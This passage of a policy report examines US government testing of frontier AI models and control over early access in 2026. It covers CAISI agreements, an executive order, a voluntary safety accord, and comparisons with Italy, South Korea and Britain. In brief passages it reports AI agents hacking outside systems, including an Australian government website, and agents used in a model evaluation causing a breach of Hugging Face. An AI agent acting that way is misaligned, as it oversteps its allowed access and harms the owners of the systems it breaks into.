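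NIST gave the fullest public description of the agreements on 5 May 2026. CAISI may test a model before and after release, often in a version with fewer safeguards. It can do some of this work in classified settings, which is useful because a question that checks whether a model could help build a weapon may itself be secret. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's group on AI and national security. Microsoft also agreed to develop shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists and to probe its models for "unexpected behaviours", according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

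NIST did not say how many of CAISI's 40-plus evaluations took place before release, or whether any led a developer to change or delay a model. The figure therefore shows that CAISI tested models regularly, but not that the tests made anyone safer.

The parties have not published the agreements, so outsiders have to rely on announcements like this one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the original memoranda were not legally binding. A developer could therefore withhold a model without breaking any law, and NIST describes no power for CAISI to stop a release. CAISI also does not have to publish what it learns.

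### Five developers, including an excluded one

The three new agreements carried out the administration's promise, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to work with companies on checking models for national security risks. They came while officials were alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Commerce renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the plan and Lutnick's directives, and a spokesperson described them as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither the government nor the companies said which terms had changed.

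So Anthropic was one department's testing partner while another department was excluding it. By then the California court had suspended the president's order against using Anthropic's technology.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon also had little to do with testing. The company could let CAISI examine a model without giving up its position on surveillance or weapons, because testing a model doesn't require an agreement on how the military may use it.

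But the agreement did not stop the same department from restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 five weeks later.

### The removal of Collin Burns and the troubles that followed

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take it. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic during the administration's dispute with the company. MeriTalk, which also cites the Post, reports that he was removed after the White House realised where he had worked.

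Commerce gave a milder account. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes no objection to Anthropic and reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. By the department's account, it had "decided to move in a different direction" and picked Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, while Burns was still being onboarded. The accounts are broadly compatible, since a director in his first week is still being onboarded, and "a different direction" doesn't explain why Commerce changed its mind so soon after choosing Burns.

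If the Post is right, a civilian testing body lost its director because of a dispute over military contracts. That is a serious problem for an agency that needs people who understand frontier models, because many of them have worked for the companies that build them. People also move from the agency to those companies, as Elizabeth Kelly did when she joined Anthropic after leading the institute under Biden. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that he wanted talented people to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some of them would surely come from a company that was in a dispute with the White House.

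Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and in November CAISI still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

CAISI's public work suffered as well. Commerce removed the May announcement from its website within a week of publishing it, and Rozen, reporting for Reuters, could not get an explanation. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal expected internal testing to continue, but some officials thought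 the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

The pause had at least one exception. NIST later listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. An unfavourable finding about a Chinese model causes the White House little trouble, but a finding about an American model might embarrass a company or reveal a weakness to attackers. On 26 June, Senator Budd asked that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers.

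By October the White House was planning to bring three senior CAISI officials under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. The Associated Press reported that critics of the move feared the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money.

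### Why the testing continued

The change of mission best explains why the agreements survived in 2025. A test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon is as useful to an administration worried about China as to one worried about safety. Lutnick could therefore attack his predecessors' approach while keeping most of their programme. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited the continuity to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. That support probably helped, but it would have been harder to act on if the work could have been justified only on the Biden order's terms.

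The burden of testing was too small to give the government or developers much reason to end it. CAISI's small budget had not changed in three years. Developers contribute staff time and accept some risk of leaks, but they still make the final decisions about their launches. The small burden can explain why the agreements were left in place, but not why Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined.

Mutual benefit explains that more convincingly. As models became better at hacking, officials had a greater need to know what was coming, and companies had more use for testers with access to classified information. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in early June. Kratsios's emphasis changed too. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, in January he wanted the agency to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength.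 By July he was asking for people and money to test models.

The companies may also have hoped to avoid mandatory review of new models. Reports that the White House was considering it appeared the day before the May announcement, and a company facing that prospect has a good reason to show that voluntary testing works. But the threat can't fully explain the agreements, because three of them could hardly have been negotiated overnight and the administration had promised such partnerships ten months earlier.

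It is harder to judge how much the technical staff mattered. The agreements outlasted Kelly, Burns and Fall, and all five developers were still working with CAISI when Fall left, according to Quartz (2026). The agreements clearly did not depend on one director's personal relationships. Lower-level engineers may have kept the work going, or a loose agreement may need little maintenance. The transfer of senior officials to the White House would be a better test of the staff's importance, because it affects the people who stayed through the earlier changes.

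Low visibility seems to have helped the agreements survive in 2026. The website announcement disappeared and the reports mostly stopped, but testing continued in private. Neither side had to defend a particular result in public, unlike in February, when Anthropic and the Pentagon had to defend their positions. But the secrecy may have had a practical cause, since officials worried about attackers misusing the strongest models. It also makes the arrangement's success hard to measure, because outsiders would not know if the tests became less frequent or less thorough while the agreement formally remained in place.

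### Bills to give CAISI a legal basis

CAISI still depends on the executive branch's willingness to keep it. In January 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and Kratsios agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law. Several proposals would do so.

On 26 February, Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards and set up testing facilities with national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Young, 2026). It would also make it easier for agencies to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards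 Center*. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but never became law. Another bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, went to committee on 27 April, and BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows no movement since.

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But it would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, which is far more contentious than the future of a small testing agency.

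Obernolte's separate bill, H.R. 9363, has got further. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records that it was introduced on 18 June and approved by the House science committee a week later, and lists no later action. The committee voted unanimously. The bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, double the current $10 million, although Obernolte thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. According to Roll Call (2026), he proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

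A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and easier to fund. But it would not have kept Burns in his job or the reports public unless Congress had also limited the White House's control over staff and publication.

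## Who decides which organisations get new models first?

Until June 2026, AI companies chose for themselves who got a new model early. Since then, the White House has had a large say in who gets early access to the models that are best at hacking, but it has not disclosed the rules it uses. A company without early access has to wait while competitors that have it repair their software.

### The companies' own schemes

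Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders access to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. At the launch, Anthropic announced that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 organisations got access at first. By 2 June, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. Anthropic had consulted the US government about the expansion but set the conditions for new participants itself.

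OpenAI launched Daybreak in May as a more open alternative. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes three tiers, starting with the ordinary GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI's commercial models block most cybersecurity prompts, but Daybreak removes many of those filters for its members, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Individuals and organisations can both apply, and OpenAI may ask them about their security skills and planned defensive work. Members may not resell their access or test a system without its owner's permission.

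A developer is well placed to run a scheme like this because it knows what its model can do and can close the account of anyone who misuses it. But it has a commercial reason to favour large customers, and it is less likely than government agencies to know which small water companies foreign hackers are targeting.

### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He left the companies a part in choosing early users but brought the government into the choice. Under the text in the Federal Register, agencies had to design a framework that lets a developer do three things:

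- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it;
- work with the government to select those trusted partners.

The model therefore goes to the government, then to the chosen partners, and then to everyone else. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's period of access. Trump set no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before everyone else, and gave no test for choosing them beyond the broad aims of secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company might overlook these organisations if it started with its best customers.

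A model's hacking ability alone determines whether it is covered. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. Officials measure hacking ability with classified tests before the NSA's director decides. The order lets developers ask whether a model is covered, since they can't easily work this out themselves.

No single agency is in charge. The Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to design the framework together, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with a rejected draft from May, which gave the government up to 90 days with a model and left Commerce off the list of officials to consult. Some people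 in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Ten days after the order was signed, Commerce used its separate export powers to cut off Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls that action a stark contradiction of the order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. But the disclaimer means only that the part of the order about frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce relied on export law, so it did not break the order. Still, a developer who read the order in early June could reasonably have concluded that it needed no government agreement to release a model.

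### The GPT-5.6 preview

The White House began limiting early access before its framework was ready. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" in a post and promised to make the model generally available as fast as possible.

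The preview started on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI said in its announcement that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which may mean just that officials saw a list. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably the better guide because Altman was explaining to his own staff how the launch would work, although he also had a reason to attribute the delay to someone else.

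OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). No law required OpenAI to agree to the request, but refusing would have been a large risk two weeks after Commerce had shut off a competitor's best models. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

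On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The wait had lasted only 12 days, but OpenAI could not have counted on such a short wait because no rule limited how long the preview could last.

### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

In the same order, Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may scan the same code and send the same report to one overworked volunteer. Gold Eagle collects these reports, checks that the flaws are real, and decides which ones engineers should repair first. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with companies that join voluntarily.

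The White House would not name those companies, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Joining also carried some legal uncertainty. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted in July that the main legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were due to expire on 30 September.

Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the White House was dictating who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the story, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. Quartz (2026) summarises the story more cautiously, describing Gold Eagle as a programme that "would create" a central body with this authority. The White House replied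 that participation was voluntary and that it did not approve private companies' releases.

The order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing who gets a model. The framework for frontier models covers that choice, and the National Law Review treats the two as separate. But the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are involved in both, so the same people may well be doing both jobs. That would explain why CNBC's sources connected the partner lists with Gold Eagle.

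The White House's denial was about releases and did not address who chose the early users. The GPT-5.6 preview is good evidence that officials influenced that choice at least once. There is less evidence for Glasswing and Daybreak, where the claim comes from anonymous sources and the companies have continued to run their own schemes. OpenAI added two new Daybreak tiers in August. Anthropic restricted its next model, Mythos 5.1, to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to the release history in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

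The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that trusted-partner status might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Part of the confusion comes from the term itself. By mid-summer, officials and companies had used "trusted partner" for the firms in the GPT-5.6 preview, for the organisations that Commerce exempted from the Mythos licence requirement, and for whoever the government and developers might choose together under the June order. A company in one group could not assume that it belonged to another. Daybreak, by contrast, has a public application form.

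### What is known of the August framework

On Tuesday 4 August, the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration said it did not plan to publish the framework. Much of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

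By these accounts, the framework covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), state of the art, and a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The second term is potentially much broader than the hacking ability that Trump specified in June, and could include biological or chemical dangers, for example.

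The government may have a model for up to 30 days before release. It told companies to hand over versions that are as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the results more reliable, since officials may learn little about the final product from testing a half-trained model. But officials are also likely to find any problem after the company has announced a release date and booked its computing power, when it has the most to lose from a delay. A mixed group of administration officials does the review, so a company that disagrees with the result may not know whom to persuade.

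Submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during this time, and Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the framework covers how companies use their models before release, which earlier proposals mostly ignored. That use can be dangerous. OpenAI researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to agents being used in the evaluation of an unreleased model. But AI companies rely on their newest models for their own engineering, and a month without one is a lot to give up for a voluntary review.

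Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to fall outside the framework. Excluding them from the trusted-partner stage makes sense, because nobody can control who uses a model after its weights are public. Excluding them from testing makes less sense, because a government needs warning of a dangerous model even more when the developer cannot withdraw it. The exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, although these companies would have been unlikely to volunteer.

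Some American developers of open models told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them. Others didn't know whether they could submit their models for review.

### Should the framework be secret?

The government has reasonable grounds for keeping at least some of it secret. If it published its hacking tests, foreign intelligence services would learn what American agencies look for, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. If it published the list of trusted partners, hackers would know where to steal a login for one of the world's best hacking tools. Companies also hand over trade secrets during a review, and the June order requires the government to protect them. Officials may want to revise the rules quickly as models improve, which is easier if nobody outside has relied on the old version.

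These are good arguments for hiding the test questions and perhaps the partners' names, but much weaker ones for hiding the definitions, the time limits, the officials responsible, or how to apply and appeal. The government publishes its criteria for security clearances without listing the people who hold them, and it could do the same here. Flexibility also creates a problem for companies, because a developer that meets an unexpected delay cannot tell whether the rules have changed or whether officials are treating it worse than its competitors.

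Groups that rarely agree about AI have objected to the secrecy. On 9 September a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026), praised the administration's efforts but insisted that the review process be public. ARI had argued in August that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook".

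On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration.

The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. It imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a rival's. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but the examples are fair because the losing side might never find out if the process is secret.

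The critics want different replacements. Thierer objects that the government is taking too much control. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant it a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge and co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led framework. Publication would let them all argue about the same document, though it would not settle their disagreement.

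The companies that attended the briefing have less reason to complain, because they know rules that their smaller competitors do not. By one account, only a handful attended.

### The accord of 29 September

By late September the White House faced a more public problem than choosing early users. OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems, including an Australian government website, and former employees of AI companies were warning of human extinction. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a poll taken before the November elections in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails. Trump had earlier dismissed such fears as a hoax, but on 29 September he invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch and signed a one-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia,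 OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

The signatories set out four layers of control, which Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* summarises:

1. **Controls on the model.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways.
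2. **An internal team.** Its job is to check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent firm or evaluator makes the same check.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies have long worked in a similar way, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. But the use of an outside auditor was surprising here. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best able to do such work because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

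Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mondaq's analysis notes that it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or certification. It also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. The signatories did write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, which is a little firmer than the much-criticised phrase "believe each company should implement". Signatories were already taking some of the measures or had promised to, as NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out.

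Trump said at the time that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, now appears to have that job. It adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026, Semafor). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, who called Anthropic a danger to the supply chain and wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum against it, so the company is now discussing its safety controls with him.

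The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| By the end of | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| December 2026 | Set up the internal team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and schedule for the technical controls |
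| January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for the controls, and try to have the independent board committee meet to check compliance |

The promises are still voluntary, as Stan noted on 6 December, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 31 December and wait a year for its report. The auditors will also start a month before the deadline for settling the standards that companies might be judged against, and the companies write those standards themselves. Still, the dates improve on the original page, because in January anyone can ask a signatory whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will find that hard to explain.

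### How the accord fits with the June order

The accord supplements the June order. None of its four layers gives the government early access to a model or a say in who gets one first, so it could not replace the August framework.

| | June order | September accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Who outside the company gets a model before general release | How the company controls its own models |
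| Dangers covered | Advanced hacking ability | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended behaviour by models |
| Who judges the model or its controls | Government testers, with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board |
| When | Before release | During training and after release |
| Future regulation | This part of the order authorises no mandatory licensing | "It may make sense to codify" the steps into law |

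A developer can easily take part in both government testing and audits, and in some ways the two complement each other. Government testers see a model for a month at most, while an auditor could watch all year how a company handles its models. The auditor may also catch dangers unrelated to hacking.

But the two documents reflect different views about whom to trust. In June Trump gave the most sensitive judgement to an intelligence agency, and in September he praised the companies for "self-policing". An auditor might be satisfied with a model's safeguards when the NSA's experts are not, much as Anthropic and the White House disagreed about Fable. Neither document provides a way to settle such a disagreement. The company would have to decide whether to wait, knowing that Commerce has already shut off one developer's models by letter.

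## Do relations change as abruptly outside the United States?

Governments elsewhere have shut out AI services just as suddenly. In 2023 Italy stopped ChatGPT with an order that took effect when OpenAI received it, and the service returned 29 days later. South Korea's break with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 was milder. In both cases the regulator publicly told the company what to fix. Britain's agreements with developers have held so far. For governments that rely on American models, the most abrupt change of 2026 came from the US government, in a dispute that did not involve them.

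### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation, and on 30 March its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He used an urgent procedure that let him act alone, and the authority's other members ratified the order on 8 April. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

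The Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of data. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the Garante complained that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training models on it, and did not check ages, although its own terms required users to be at least 13. The Garante also complained that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people.

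OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April and spoke to the Garante by video two days later. On 11 April the regulator set nine conditions, printed in full in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The ban would lapse once OpenAI had met seven of them, and it had until 30 April to do so:

- publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data to train its models;
- show Italian users that notice before they register or log back in;
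- let people object to its use of data about them that it obtained from others;
- let people have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- let users object to training on their data if it chose legitimate interest;
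- ask Italian users their age and turn away minors.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and propose a proper age verification system by 31 May.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante stated the same day that ChatGPT was available again (ANSA, 2023). But the company had not followed every condition exactly. Its age check admitted users aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed. It also said that it was still researching how to correct false information and that people could send requests by email or through a form. The Garante evidently cared more about the company's cooperation than about perfect compliance.

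The goodwill did not last. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that OpenAI started the information campaign without the regulator's agreement, and that the regulator strongly objected in May 2023. In that decision, the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for the campaign and several breaches of the GDPR, and ordered a new six-month campaign.

A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depended on which regulator had authority. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally opened its case. The court held that the Garante should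 then have handed the case to the Irish regulator. The legal dispute lasted almost three years, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for one month of it.

### South Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. On 31 January the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), asked the company how it handled users' data. DeepSeek appointed a local agent and conceded that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. The PIPC recommended a pause while the company fixed the problems, and DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). Existing users could keep using the app, and anyone could still use the website. The PIPC only advised users not to enter personal information.

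The legal ground was South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, but the PIPC had not ordered anything. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) calls the suspension "self-imposed". That is formally correct, just as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was formally voluntary. Unlike in the OpenAI case, however, the PIPC announced its request within two days and explained it.

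On 24 April the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent, and had passed the text of their prompts to Volcano, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives the regulator's estimate that this affected about 1.5 million users. That looks too high, because it equals the app's 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count a regular user many times.

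By then DeepSeek had let users opt out of training (from 17 March) and stopped sending prompts to Volcano (on 10 April). The PIPC still wanted it to establish a legal basis for transfers abroad, delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, and publish a privacy policy in Korean. It also advised the company to delete children's data and improve its security.

These were also recommendations, but they could become binding. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) explains that if DeepSeek accepted them within 10 days, they would legally count as a correction order. The company would then have 60 days to report on its progress, and the PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks.

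Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped. DeepSeek had a Korean privacy policy by then, but the PIPC had not yet confirmed that the prompts sent to Volcano had been deleted, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Like the Garante, the PIPC accepted the company's return before all the work was complete and kept the power to check afterwards.

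| | Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | United States and Fable 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of measure | Binding order | Recommendation, which the company accepted | Binding letter |
| Area of law | Privacy | Privacy | Export control |
| Who lost access | Everyone in Italy | People who wanted to download the app | Everyone, worldwide |
| When the public learned the terms for a return | After about two weeks | After 68 days | On the day the controls ended |
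| Length of the restriction | 29 days | 72 days | 18 days |

A restricted service does not return automatically. In early 2025 the Garante also restricted two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026). The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. OpenAI in Italy and DeepSeek in Korea, by contrast, accepted the national regulator's authority early on, which gave the two sides something to negotiate.

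### Britain's agreements with developers

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with three of the largest developers. The first was the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 14 February 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced its own, signed by Altman and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, on 21 July. Google DeepMind followed in December and promised British scientists priority access to some of its research tools.

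These agreements are mainly about using AI in public services and the economy. Under its agreement with Anthropic, the government chose the company to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the main public services website, starting with help for people looking for jobs.

Britain also tests frontier models through UK AISI. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in 2026 UK AISI helped look for jailbreaks in Fable 5 before its launch. Testing continued after Britain changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own.

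Neither Britain nor any of the three companies is known to have withdrawn from these arrangements, but the arrangements are easy to keep. A memorandum of understanding commits its parties to little, and a job-search assistant does not raise the questions about weapons and surveillance that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the Ministry of Defence demanded Claude "for all lawful uses", Britain might have the same dispute with Anthropic.

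The American exclusion of Anthropic did not deter other allies either. On 1 April 2026, four weeks after the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk, the Australian Government (2026) published its own memorandum with Anthropic. Under it, the company will work with Australia's AI Safety Institute on emerging risks and technical exchanges.

But Britain and Australia cannot guarantee their access. Lutnick's letter of 12 June made no exception for friendly governments. An allied government could therefore have an excellent relationship with Anthropic and still lose access to the company's best models because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

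### What allies lost in June

UK AISI is the clearest example of an allied public body that worked with these models before the shutdown. Anthropic also had international partners in Project Glasswing. There is less evidence about other public users. Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock* relays a report by the Danish broadcaster TV 2 that companies and public authorities in Europe had already used Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The report probably refers mostly to Fable 5, since few organisations had access to Mythos 5.

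At first Europeans lost no more than Americans did, but foreign partners had to wait longer to get Mythos 5 back. The practical loss was small for a hospital or tax office that had only just started trying Fable, but potentially much greater for foreign defenders who were using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did.

The shutdown also changed how officials thought about future projects. Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, said that the country had "rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves". Denmark expects AI to save its public sector at least 50 million working hours by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs.

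The European Commission responded cautiously. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. National leaders went further and were united in wanting European frontier models, according to Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*.

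### Build, buy or bargain?

The researchers quoted by The Decoder agreed that Europe had a problem but differed on the solution. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, because American ones can disappear at any time, sometimes for unclear reasons. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", named after the European aircraft maker, with joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing.

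Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He proposed that Europe secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, and back them with credible threats over trade.

Contracts alone would not have helped in June. Anthropic already had contracts with its customers and still had to switch the models off, because a company cannot promise that its own government won't intervene. The threats in Röttger's proposal are more useful, since they give Washington a reason not to intervene. But they would also be risky for a continent that depends on American technology in many other ways.

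Building models at home would solve the problem more completely, but it would take a long time. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that the French developer Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity to run them.

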